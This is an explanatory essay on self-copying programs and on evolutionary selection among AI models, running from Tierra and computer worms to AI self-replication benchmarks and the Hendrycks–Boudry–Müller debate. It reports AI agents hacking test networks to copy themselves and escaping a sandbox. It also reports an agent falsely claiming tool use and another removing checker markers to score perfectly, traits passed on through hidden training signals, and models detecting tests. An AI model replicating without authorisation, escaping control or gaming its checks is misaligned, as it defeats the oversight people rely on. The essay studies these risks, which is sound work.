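1. What do machines copy? They copy files and messages, often with a record of the source, so their lineages should be easier to trace than those of jokes or recipes. "Digital information" is too broad to test, though, so researchers would have to choose a particular kind.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? Some do. MP3 files spread partly because they were small enough to send over slow connections, and every copy was just as small. But that was also why people liked them.
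3. Who selects, and for what? Software does more of it than it used to, mostly by standards that companies set. In 2009 Blackmore thought people still did much of the selecting, and gave this as the reason why the web was so full of sex, drugs, food and music.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? They buy phones, keep them charged and learn to use them. This helps nearly all digital information to spread, so it gives no variant an advantage over its rivals, and selection among variants can't explain it. (Kelly's technium, which has no rivals at all, has a similar problem.)
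5. Could people stop it? A sceptic asked Blackmore about turning off the electricity. Residua's *Genes, Memes, Temes* (2015) quotes her reply that the system would keep going as long as one copy of the internet's protocols survived and "a few people have solar-powered devices". But those few people would have to want to restart it. Most files stop spreading when people lose interest in them, but computer worms can copy themselves onto machines whose owners never wanted them.

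## Programs that copy themselves

Alfred Marshall's imaginary machine made others like itself, but he didn't explain how. A machine working from a plan would need a plan of the whole machine, including the plan itself, which would have to include a smaller plan, and so on for ever. The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in the late 1940s by having the machine use its plan twice, once as instructions to follow and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting.

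Write $\phi(X)$ for a description of a machine $X$. Von Neumann's design has three working parts:

- A constructor, $A$, reads $\phi(X)$ and builds $X$.
- A copier, $B$, makes another $\phi(X)$.
- A controller, $C$, runs $A$ and then $B$, and puts the new description inside the new machine.

If these parts start with $\phi(A+B+C)$, they build another $A+B+C$ and give it its own description, so the offspring can repeat the process. The parent can also contain machinery $D$ that does a different job, with $D$ included in the description. An accidental change to the description of $D$ gives the offspring a different $D$, and later generations inherit the change because the copier copies the altered description as faithfully as the original. The offspring do not inherit damage to the parent's own $D$. Cells similarly build proteins from DNA and also copy the DNA, though nobody knew its structure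 until 1953.

Von Neumann proved that machines could reproduce and pass on changes, but his own machine would be very bad at evolving, because almost any change to it stops it working. He designed it for a grid of cells with 29 possible states each. Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published the first full implementation in 1995, using a slightly richer grid. Its description took up 145,315 cells, and it needed 63 billion steps to make one copy.

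### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted to watch evolution happen inside a computer. Random changes break most ordinary programs, so he invented Tierra, a simulated computer with a more forgiving language of only 32 instructions. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) describes what happened when he put a single self-copying program into Tierra's memory.

Ray's ancestor program was 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, reserved a free block of memory of that size, copied itself there one instruction at a time and started the copy running. The memory held 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 copies of the ancestor. When it filled up, the system deleted programs, usually the oldest, though programs that made errors tended to be deleted sooner. The system also changed random bits in memory and introduced occasional copying mistakes. Ray set these rules but didn't specify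 which programs the system should favour.

Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. A single mutation could produce one by making a program miscalculate where it ended, so that it copied only its first 45 instructions and left out its copying code. But programs in Tierra could run one another's code, and the short ones used the copying code of full-length programs nearby. They multiplied faster because they had less to copy. They couldn't multiply without these hosts, so when they crowded out too many of them, their own numbers fell too.

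Some of the full-length programs then changed so that the 45-instruction parasites couldn't use them, but a 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could. Other programs became what Ray called hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, it ended up copying the hyper-parasite. In some runs this wiped out the parasites, and the survivors evolved into programs that could copy themselves only in groups. Cheats with 27 instructions then exploited these groups. Evolution also made copying more efficient. The ancestor took 839 steps to copy itself, while one 22-instruction descendant took 146.

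The parasites' loss of the copying code is a selfish trait in the full technical sense, because it was heritable, made them multiply faster, and took memory from their hosts. Nobody selected it to take advantage of anyone. Tierra therefore shows that blind selection among programs can quickly produce selfish traits from an ancestor that had none.

But the hosts were other programs, not people. Ray supplied the ancestor, the electricity and a language designed to survive mutation. His programs could run only on the simulated computer, so they were harmless data to a real one. Researchers who built similar systems have generally found that the systems eventually stop producing novelty, and many of Tierra's successes came from removing code or using another program's code.

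### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first program by hand, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, most of them at Google, found that self-copying programs can arise without anyone writing one. In *Computational Life* (2024), they started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round they paired the strings at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as a program for a limited number of steps, and split it in two again. The language had ten instructions, some of which copied a byte from one place to another, and all other byte values did nothing. A string could overwrite its partner or itself, and the system had no goal or reward.

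Very little happened at first, but in about 40% of runs, a self-copying program appeared within 16,000 rounds and quickly took over. The researchers could detect this by compressing the whole collection, because thousands of copies of the same program compress far better than random bytes. Self-copying programs still arose when the researchers switched off random mutation, so most of the necessary variation must have come from strings rewriting one another.

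The result held in several other languages, including the machine code of the Z80, a processor in many home computers of the 1980s. It did not hold in Subleq, a language with a single instruction. Self-copying programs are possible in Subleq, but the known ones are longer, and a longer program is less likely to arise by chance.

These experiments show that the first replicator can arise without anyone intending it, which removes one possible objection to blind selection among programs. They don't show that one is likely to arise by chance on the internet. Every string in the experiments got a regular turn to run and could write over its neighbour, whereas ordinary operating systems prevent programs from overwriting one another and don't run random data.

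### Worms without evolution

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released one that reached roughly 10% of the computers on the early internet within 24 hours (Edwards, 2026, *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*). Morris hadn't meant to do any damage, but his worm copied itself onto the same machines over and over, which made them slow down and crash. In 2003 a worm called Slammer infected about 75,000 machines, and at first the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds.

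Worms meet Blackmore's criterion for copying better than almost anything else, because machines copy them even though the machines' owners don't want them. Yet after nearly four decades, there is little sign of worms evolving on their own on real computers, as programs did in Tierra. New worms build on old ones, but people write the changes.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, and its developers released five versions in about five months, partly in response to what defenders did. They then stopped updating it, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later. Nobody seems to have found a version from that period that acquired a new ability by itself.

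In the 1990s, viruses that spread in Microsoft Word documents sometimes lost or garbled part of their code by accident, and antivirus researchers such as Vesselin Bontchev catalogued damaged versions that could still spread. Later copies inherited these changes, as in Tierra, but the changes mostly removed code.

Computers copy worms as exactly as any other file, so selection has very few differences to act on. Outbreaks also last only a few generations. The Slammer worm could reach 75,000 machines in 17 doublings, far too few for small advantages to add up.

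### How reassuring are worms?

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, calls computer viruses the closest analogue to AI systems that reproduce in the wild. He expects such systems to appear eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them deliberately. But virus writers and defenders have been in an arms race for decades, and neither side has won permanently. Defenders update their protection long before every computer is infected, and Boudry expects them to respond to feral AIs in the same way, with help from obedient ones.

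But he also accepts that an imperfect attempt to delete self-copying AIs could breed AIs that are harder to delete, just as antibiotics breed resistant bacteria. He compares this to a version of the sorcerer's apprentice story in which every blow of the axe selects for tougher brooms.

We can't learn much about that danger from the history of worms, because their evolution has depended on human authors. Deleting most copies of Conficker didn't produce a hardier version, because the surviving copies were the same as the deleted ones. They survived because they happened to be on computers that nobody updated, and a program can't pass that on. Boudry's reassurance is therefore strong for replicators that change only when a person edits them, but much weaker for any that can change by themselves.

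AI could weaken the reassurance even if people keep writing the worms. Willison (2026) quotes a security firm, Calif, that demonstrated a worm for the messaging app WeChat in September. Working with AI, its team found the flaw and built a first working attack in about two days, then took another week to build the worm. Calif says this used to take a larger team months. People still decided what to target, so this is human-directed selection, but defenders would have less time between versions.

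A worm could also contain an AI model that determines what it does on each new machine. Scientific American reports that researchers built one without models from companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Such a worm would be harder to contain, because those companies can cut off a customer who misuses their models, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

### Testing AI agents

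In 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues named this worry "autonomous replication and adaptation". They meant the ability of an AI agent (a language model with software that lets it act on a computer) to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. The agents they tested completed only the easiest tasks.

A year later, researchers at Fudan University in China announced that two AI models had copied themselves. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that a model from Meta succeeded in five of ten trials and one from Alibaba in nine. The researchers had told the models to do it and given them suitable software. Neither model was among the most capable of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a review of the study, argues that the models plausibly crossed a red line, but suggests asking which kinds of self-replication matter.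 Copying files on a computer where a model already has permission is much easier than finding a new computer and staying on it.

Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), replicating onto another computer, and persisting there. Their test, RepliBench, has 86 tasks. In 2025 the models they tested did well at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to set up copies and keep access to them. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

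The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. These were simplified tasks in controlled settings, and the institute doubted that models would succeed under real conditions. The report also says that passing every component task wouldn't guarantee that a model could replicate itself from start to finish. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

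Clark (2026) gives a real example of such a chain in *Import AI 467*. An AI agent in one study found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them about 53% of the time, and then copied itself 88% of the time with the help of ready-made tools. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. At that rate, a copy of a worm that gets three independent attempts before someone removes it makes 1.1 new copies on average, just enough for the population to grow.

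Palisade Research, an AI safety group, recorded the fastest improvement in tests that told models to break into other computers on a test network and copy themselves there. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that within 12 months the success rate rose from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's.

The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly points out in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that the researchers had planted the weaknesses for the models to find. He expects much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He also thinks defenders would easily notice a model moving 100 gigabytes to every new machine. The 81% is good evidence that models have become better at a demanding task, but not of how often they would succeed against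 attentive defenders.

### Anthropic's warning of October 2026

Smaller models would avoid much of the size problem that O'Reilly raises. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Anthropic, 12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman say that small AI models may be only months away from being able to replicate across cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. No one could shut such a replicator down from a central point, though it might take days to double in number.

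They had three main results, which The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises together with the limits:

| Experiment | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A model with 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) tries to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware | It succeeded on 8 of 9 types | Running on a device is only one of the steps |
| The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes | It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second | The researchers set it up themselves |
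| Models try to copy across a network of 8 simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2, a larger model that anyone can download, reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials | The devices required no login, and the model in charge ran on a separate server |

At 0.39 tokens a second, a job that needs 100,000 tokens takes about three days.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, replied that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. His objection about self-replication is fair. The offspring in von Neumann's design contain a constructor and a copier, so they can make the next generation. The simulated devices were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so the experiment couldn't test whether a copy on one of them could make another.

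But Zhou and Freeman admit most of this themselves. They call the network result an upper bound on real-world success, and Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports Anthropic's statement that it hasn't shown a rogue AI spreading through real household devices. Models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman's warning is a forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The Dispute Index reports that they call this a rough estimate.

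If the estimate is right, a small model that matches GLM-5.2 could succeed against devices with no login, but a TV box would still be just as slow. Some experts in The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* suspect the company of exaggeration. Anthropic's strongest claim is a prediction, which it says goes beyond its experiments, that AI agents will run on all types of hardware, "including some that aren't under human control".

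### From copying to evolving

An AI model that could do everything in Zhou and Freeman's forecast would be an unusually adaptable worm, but it wouldn't necessarily evolve. Even Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who think the danger is urgent, write in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that the self-copying in tests so far is "not yet a consequence of evolution".

Inherited variation is one thing missing from these tests. They count successful copies, and a perfect copy of a model's weights behaves just like its parent. But part of what makes an agent distinctive is outside its weights. *Personality self-replicators* points out that text files of around 50 kilobytes define agents such as those built with the program OpenClaw. That is one two-millionth of the 100 gigabytes that worried O'Reilly. An agent can usually rewrite such a file and still work, whereas a random change to a worm usually breaks it.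 If the agent then copies the altered file, its offspring inherit the change. Text files could therefore supply the variation that ordinary worms lack.

Selection also needs many generations. Reaching eight machines from one takes only three doublings. Suppose a variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals. It needs about 96 generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, or more than nine months if each generation takes three days. The replicators would have to survive all that time while people were trying to remove them. (Agents that made deliberate improvements could have much larger advantages and need less time.)

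The copies would also need somewhere to run. The Albanian report *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, from Albeu, explains that renting a server usually requires a way to pay and sometimes proof of identity. It adds that engineers have so far contained incidents with escaping agents by turning the models off. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised copying may be more likely inside an AI company, which already has the servers and software for running large models. Hijacked household devices are free to use, but they are slow, and their owners can unplug them.

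### Five questions for self-copying programs

1. What do computers copy? With a worm, it is the program file. With an AI agent, it could be the weights, the software around them, a text file or all three, and researchers need to say which before they count copies.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? In Tierra they clearly did. Worms differ enormously in how far they spread, but nearly all the differences come from their authors. Tests of AI agents compare different companies' models, not the descendants of one agent.
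3. Who selects, and for what? Nobody did in Tierra. A worm's author chooses what to release, often for money or espionage, and defenders then remove whatever they can detect. If the copies varied, that removal would favour the ones that were hardest to detect, though no defender wants them.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? Mostly they do the opposite. They install updates and antivirus software, and companies employ people to watch their networks. Buying cheap devices that nobody will ever update does help worms, but people buy them to watch television.
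5. Could people stop it? They have contained most outbreaks, though old worms can linger for years. If a replicator doubled every three days, its numbers would grow by 26% a day, so removing slightly more than a fifth of the copies each day would make it shrink. That sounds easy, but someone whose TV box still works has little reason to check it, and the damage would mostly fall on other people.

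## AI models and who selects them

At present, people do nearly all the selecting among AI models. Companies run copies of their models on thousands of servers because customers pay to use them, and hobbyists download free models and adapt them. Researchers disagree about whether human selection will keep selfish traits from spreading.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that it won't. He begins with Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI models vary because different users want different things. New models resemble earlier ones because companies reuse designs, data and training methods, even when they train a model from scratch. Some models also spread further than others. Bicycles meet the same conditions, so his conclusion depends on the effects of competition.

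Hendrycks expects many rounds of competition between companies to produce AIs that deceive people and seek power, whatever their designers intended. Suppose a company carefully checks its AI's decisions. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, and rivals that have dropped them are moving faster. The company drops them too, then gives the AI vaguer goals and more power, such as access to bank accounts. Or suppose one firm tells its AI not to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, as well as some things that are profitable but illegal, so more firms copy it.

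He lists features that could help an AI spread, including being useful, merely appearing useful, and being hard to switch off. If a company can easily remove one AI but has built another into its daily operations, it will probably keep the second. This is closer to lock-in than to a selfish trait, unless later models inherit whatever made the AI hard to remove and spread because of it in ways that harm their customers.

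Hendrycks's historical evidence is the change from programs that engineers could inspect to programs they mostly can't. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules. Modern AI models learn from data and have abilities their developers didn't predict. Hendrycks says that competition led developers to trade safety for performance. That seems right, and it shows how a property can spread without anyone wanting it. Developers chose the new methods because they worked better, and the resulting models were also opaque. But the opacity didn't help the models spread, and it hasn't obviously made their users worse off.

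He also uses "selfish" more broadly than the definition of a selfish trait allows. He says an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, a power loom that put weavers out of work was selfish, even though it benefited the mill owner who bought it.

### Darwinian spaces

In a 2025 reply to Hendrycks in *Philosophical Studies*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that he changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a minimal definition, which also covers dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI. He then predicts that AI will be selfish, but they argue that selfishness is typical only of blind selection.

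They describe the difference using an idea from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. He treats each evolving population as a point in a space with several dimensions, such as how accurately parents pass on their features and how much success depends on those features rather than on luck. Another dimension is smoothness, or how far small changes usually make only small differences to success, which allows improvements to build up gradually. Populations in one corner of the space are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. Most computer viruses are marginal because they hardly vary.

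Here is roughly how AI models compare on some of these dimensions, together with the one that Boudry and Friederich consider most important, which is how far intelligent choosers direct the process:

| | Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic | Pedigree dogs | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of inheritance | High, with occasional mutations | High | Exact between copies of one model, much lower between versions |
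| Size of changes | Mostly small | Mostly small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Sources of inherited features | The parent cell, and sometimes unrelated bacteria | Two parents | Earlier versions, rival products and published research |
| Who selects | Nobody | Breeders | Companies, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens when AI developers borrow freely from one another, because the lineages mix. Bacteria give us a reason to doubt this. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes that evolved in quite different bacteria. This borrowing makes it harder to draw a family tree of whole organisms, but it can help a useful gene spread faster. A harmful component could spread between AI models in the same way.

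Their point about direction is stronger. Companies try to remove models that deceive people, just as dog owners stop vicious dogs from breeding. Competition doesn't necessarily prevent this. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of electricity, although critics once predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners and make reactors more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers don't fully understand how AI models work, and that regulators can list the ways a reactor might fail more easily than the ways an AI might. But for thousands of years breeders knew nothing about DNA and sometimes produced a poisonous potato, and their selection still wasn't blind.

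The nuclear example shows that safety can improve under competition when customers or regulators reward it. It is harder to say whether they will reward safety in AI. Airline passengers hear about crashes, but a company may never learn that its AI misled someone, and the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers.

### Breeding for intelligence

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the argument with *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS. They discuss AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They call human-directed selection the breeder scenario and blind selection the ecosystem scenario. Both sides agree that ecosystem scenarios are dangerous. Müller and colleagues add that breeding could also go wrong.

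Developers select AI models for cognitive ability, whereas farmers bred cows for milk, which didn't make the cows any better at escaping. People control cows largely because people are cleverer. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry and his colleagues there expect selection for intelligence to make AIs better at deceiving people and more likely to escape control. *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about their argument, points out that nobody has yet bred an animal to be cleverer than people.

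The Price equation makes the argument more precise. Suppose half of a developer's model variants score well on a test of ability and stop when told to in 90% of trials, while the other half score badly and stop in 94%. If the developer builds only on the high scorers, and their descendants stop at the same rate, the average falls from 92% to 90%, although nobody selected against stopping. If ability and stopping were unrelated, the average wouldn't change, and if they were positively correlated, it would rise. So the disagreement is partly about a correlation that developers could measure.

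The developer could also test for stopping directly and reject any variant that does badly. That would keep the selection term of the equation from lowering $z$, but the other term covers differences between parents and offspring. Unlike dogs, AI models increasingly help to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) treats this as a new kind of evolution, in which people control fitness and the programs determine how their descendants vary. A developer could then select correctly in every round, and $z$ could still fall if the models kept designing successors that were slightly less willing to stop.

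### Boudry's letter and the reply

Boudry answered at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and Quillette published a version of it in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He then sent PNAS a condensed version as a letter. Müller and colleagues replied in July, and Boudry answered their reply in *What Does AI Want?*.

One dispute is about the number of selectors. Anybody can copy or alter a free model, so Müller and colleagues think its spread looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry says that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of independent breeders, many of whom weren't planning anything. He thinks varied tastes should make it less likely that every AI becomes selfish. This is a good answer for features that people disagree about, but thousands of early farmers independently gave wheat tough ears because they harvested in similar ways,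 and they didn't have to notice the effect. If most users overlook the same fault in AI models, having more users won't help.

The argument about engagement (how much people use a product) is about the word "selfish". Müller and colleagues say that a developer may select for obedience, but that the platforms and users who later adapt its models may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. They compare this to breeding cannabis to make a stronger drug, and ask who was controlling whom. Boudry replies that tobacco companies also designed cigarettes to be addictive, and that their desire for profit explains the harm without any selfish replicators.

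He is right about a company that knows which feature keeps people hooked and adds it anyway. But a company might keep whichever variant people use most without knowing why they use it. Profit explains why the company measures engagement, but not which feature wins. If the winning feature harms users and nobody chose it, selection for that feature was blind even though people ran the test. Chatbots that flatter their users are a possible example. The company is still responsible for choosing a poor measure.

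They also disagree about judging AIs by behaviour alone. In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that developers can't test adequately for rare catastrophic failures if they see only what a model does. If a model fails disastrously in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss the fault about 90% of the time, but a million real conversations will produce about 100 failures. Boudry answers that breeders also judged animals by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years. But when a breeder overlooks a fault, only one dog has it, whereas a fault in an AI model is present in every copy.

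Farmers who weeded rice by eye ended up with barnyard grass that looks like rice. Something similar could happen to AI without any intent to deceive. Suppose 1% of variants have an obvious fault that testing catches 90% of the time, and another 1% have a hidden fault that it catches only 10% of the time. Developers build equally on every variant that passes, and its descendants inherit the fault. After three rounds, obvious faults have fallen to 0.001% and hidden ones to about 0.74%. Testing has made the population safer overall, but nearly all the remaining faults are the kind it usually misses. The hidden fault would become more common only if it also raised scores, or if new cases kept appearing.

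Boudry thinks talk of deceptive AI is mostly a mistake. A moth's false eyespots help its genes spread, but he says a language model in use gains nothing by deceiving anyone, and produces deceptive text because its training data contain plenty of examples of people deceiving others. Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether it came from evolution or training, and they are right that the victim has no reason to care which. Boudry is right that a deceptive answer isn't evidence of Darwinian evolution, but his point applies less clearly to a lineage of models than to a single copy in use. Developers choose which models to build on partly by their test results, so a variant that misleads a test can have more descendants.

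His best example is chess. Programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster without having become any harder to control. Müller and colleagues didn't answer this in their reply. The example shows that ability at a task doesn't have to come with a desire for power, but a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to escape. Readers commenting on Boudry's later essay raised a more relevant case, in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share models. That is evidence that general ability can weaken control, but not of selection, because nobody has shown that the agents inherited the behaviour from variants that had spread because of it.

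Boudry also says that a drive for dominance would require deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection. That may be true of complex drives, but simpler selfish traits can appear much sooner, as Tierra's parasites did after a single mutation.

The rest of the exchange is about urgency. Müller and colleagues want regulators to act now, because the possible outcomes include societal collapse and because models have already copied themselves in tests. Boudry says excessive caution has done harm before, for example by delaying vaccines and nuclear power, though he accepts that irreversible catastrophes may need a different rule. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

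### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues regard the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Jenny Zhang and colleagues described it in 2025. It is a program for breeding AI agents that write code. The language model in each agent stays the same throughout, and what evolves is the software around it:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
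2. The parent's records of failed tasks go to a language model, which proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the change.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive started with one agent. After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included better file-editing tools and a process for trying several solutions before choosing one. Later agents inherited these features, so the system evolves.

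Müller and colleagues emphasise that an agent that is better at coding should also be better at improving its own code. But, as Boudry points out, people chose both benchmarks, and the agents' scores on them determined how they reproduced. Zhang and colleagues also ran the experiment in an isolated environment and could stop it at any time. The experiment is therefore a breeder scenario by the definitions used in this dispute.

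Another experiment shows how breeding can go wrong. Agents sometimes claimed to have used a tool, such as a program that tests code, when they hadn't. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this, and used a checker that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. People had set the goal and written the test, but a variant still succeeded by only appearing to meet the goal. The researchers could find the trick because they had a complete record of a small number of agents, but it would be harder to find among thousands of variants whose code nobody reads.

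### Family trees of real models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg, provides evidence about inheritance outside the laboratory, from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People often fine-tune an existing model, which means giving it extra training for a particular purpose. Laufer and colleagues used the descriptions that people upload with their models to link each one to its parent, and then compared features such as licence, language and task.

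Models from the same family resembled one another more than unrelated models did. But siblings tended to be more alike than parents and children, whereas we would expect the opposite in asexual organisms that change slowly and at random. Suppose each child changes a yes-or-no feature with probability $m$, independently of its siblings. A parent and child then match with probability $1-m$, and two siblings match with probability $(1-m)^2+m^2$, which is higher only if $m$ is greater than ½. If 10% of children change the feature, parent and child match 90% of the time and siblings match 82% of the time. If 70% change it, the figures are 30% and 58%.

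People who adapt AI models often change certain features, and they tend to change them in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues found that models drifted from supporting several languages towards supporting only English, and from commercial licences towards more permissive ones, often in breach of the original model's licence. This supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that people direct much of the variation. It also supports the claim by Müller and colleagues that no central breeder is in charge, since the people who wrote the original licences couldn't enforce them.

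The study doesn't show what makes a model spread. A model may have thousands of descendants because the company that made it is famous. The descriptions also contain little about behaviour, so they can't show whether a tendency to mislead users passes from parent to child.

### Traits hidden in strings of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues directly tested whether one language model can inherit behaviour from another. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then used the lists to fine-tune another copy of the original model that had been told nothing about owls. This second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Lists from a model with no special liking for owls didn't have this effect.

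Harmful traits passed on too. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This model then wrote out solutions to maths problems, and the researchers discarded the incorrect ones. A model trained on the rest gave malicious answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, and some mathematics explains why. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and suppose the teacher has weights $\theta_0+\delta$, where $\delta$ is small. For any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. Training the student to match that output changes its weights by about $\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small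 positive number. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}\left(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

so a small step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. The argument doesn't work for models with different starting weights, because the same weight can do a different job in each.

Developers can therefore pass on a trait without knowing it, even if they inspect the training data, which is a problem for human-directed selection. But the experiments show inheritance, not selection, because the researchers chose every parent and the love of owls didn't help any model get copied. The need for matching weights also rules out most transmission between rival companies' models, and probably between generations if a company trains each one from scratch. The risk is greater when a developer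 uses one version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model.

### Five properties for assessors to check

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems unless they can measure it. They propose checking an AI system for five properties. The Darwin Gödel Machine has most of them:

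| Property | How an assessor might check | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| It creates new copies or instances by itself | Read the server logs | Yes, in a process that people start |
| Changes to its prompts, memories, tools or code persist | Compare files over time | Yes, in the agents' code |
| It produces variation, for example by rewriting itself | Trace each change to its source | Yes |
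| Rewards, benchmarks, market success, survival or the like act as selection pressures | Compare the number of descendants that different variants leave | Yes, through benchmark scores |
| It has access to the outside world, such as cloud services or robots | Examine its permissions | Very little, because of the isolated environment |

An assessor with access to a developer's systems could observe all five now, although selection would be hard to measure in a product with many users. Outsiders could observe much less, so Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of prompts and memories as well as models. They also propose limits on release, including a ban on agents obtaining their own cloud computing, and tests of whether a system shuts down when told to.

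The records would be useful whichever side is right. But the list is an incomplete measure of danger, because it puts benchmarks and evading detection under the same heading. The NASA program that designed antennas would have at least three of the properties. Assessors would also need to ask who sets the standard for selection and whether that person could change it.

### Results that would move each side

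No one has published evidence that a harmful trait has become more common over several generations of AI models because it helped them spread. Developers could look for such evidence by giving many variants of one model the same safety training, then testing whether the more capable variants stop less reliably when told to. If they consistently do, that would support the warning about breeding for intelligence. If they stop just as reliably or more so, Boudry's chess example would look more relevant.

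Successive model releases would provide another test. Boudry says that companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models, and he cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have been scoring better on alignment tests, which measure whether they behave as people intend. Hendrycks's case would be much stronger if a behaviour kept increasing for several generations while developers selected against it, and if the variants that showed more of it had more descendants. Better test scores support Boudry's view only if problems in ordinary use also decline, since a model can improve its score by detecting when it is being tested.

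In an ecosystem scenario, the decisive evidence would be a population of AI agents that nobody wanted, that kept reproducing, and whose later members inherited ways of avoiding removal. Both sides agree that this would be dangerous, though the agents might be fairly tame at first. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because people bred their ancestors.

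### Five questions for AI models

1. What do people copy? They copy weights, and often the software and prompts that go with them. Developers also copy one another's methods. Researchers can trace many public models to their parents, but companies keep most of their own lineages private.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? Yes for price and ability, which also matter to users. Cloud and colleagues showed that malicious behaviour can be heritable, but not that it helps a model to spread.
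3. Who selects, and for what? Developers select for test scores, safety and profit, customers for usefulness and price, and hobbyists for whatever they like. Selection is blind for any feature that affects these choices without anyone noticing it.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? Hendrycks expects them to check AIs less and delegate more. That would increase the use of AI in general, but it would favour a particular variant only if people found that variant easier to trust, or harder to remove.
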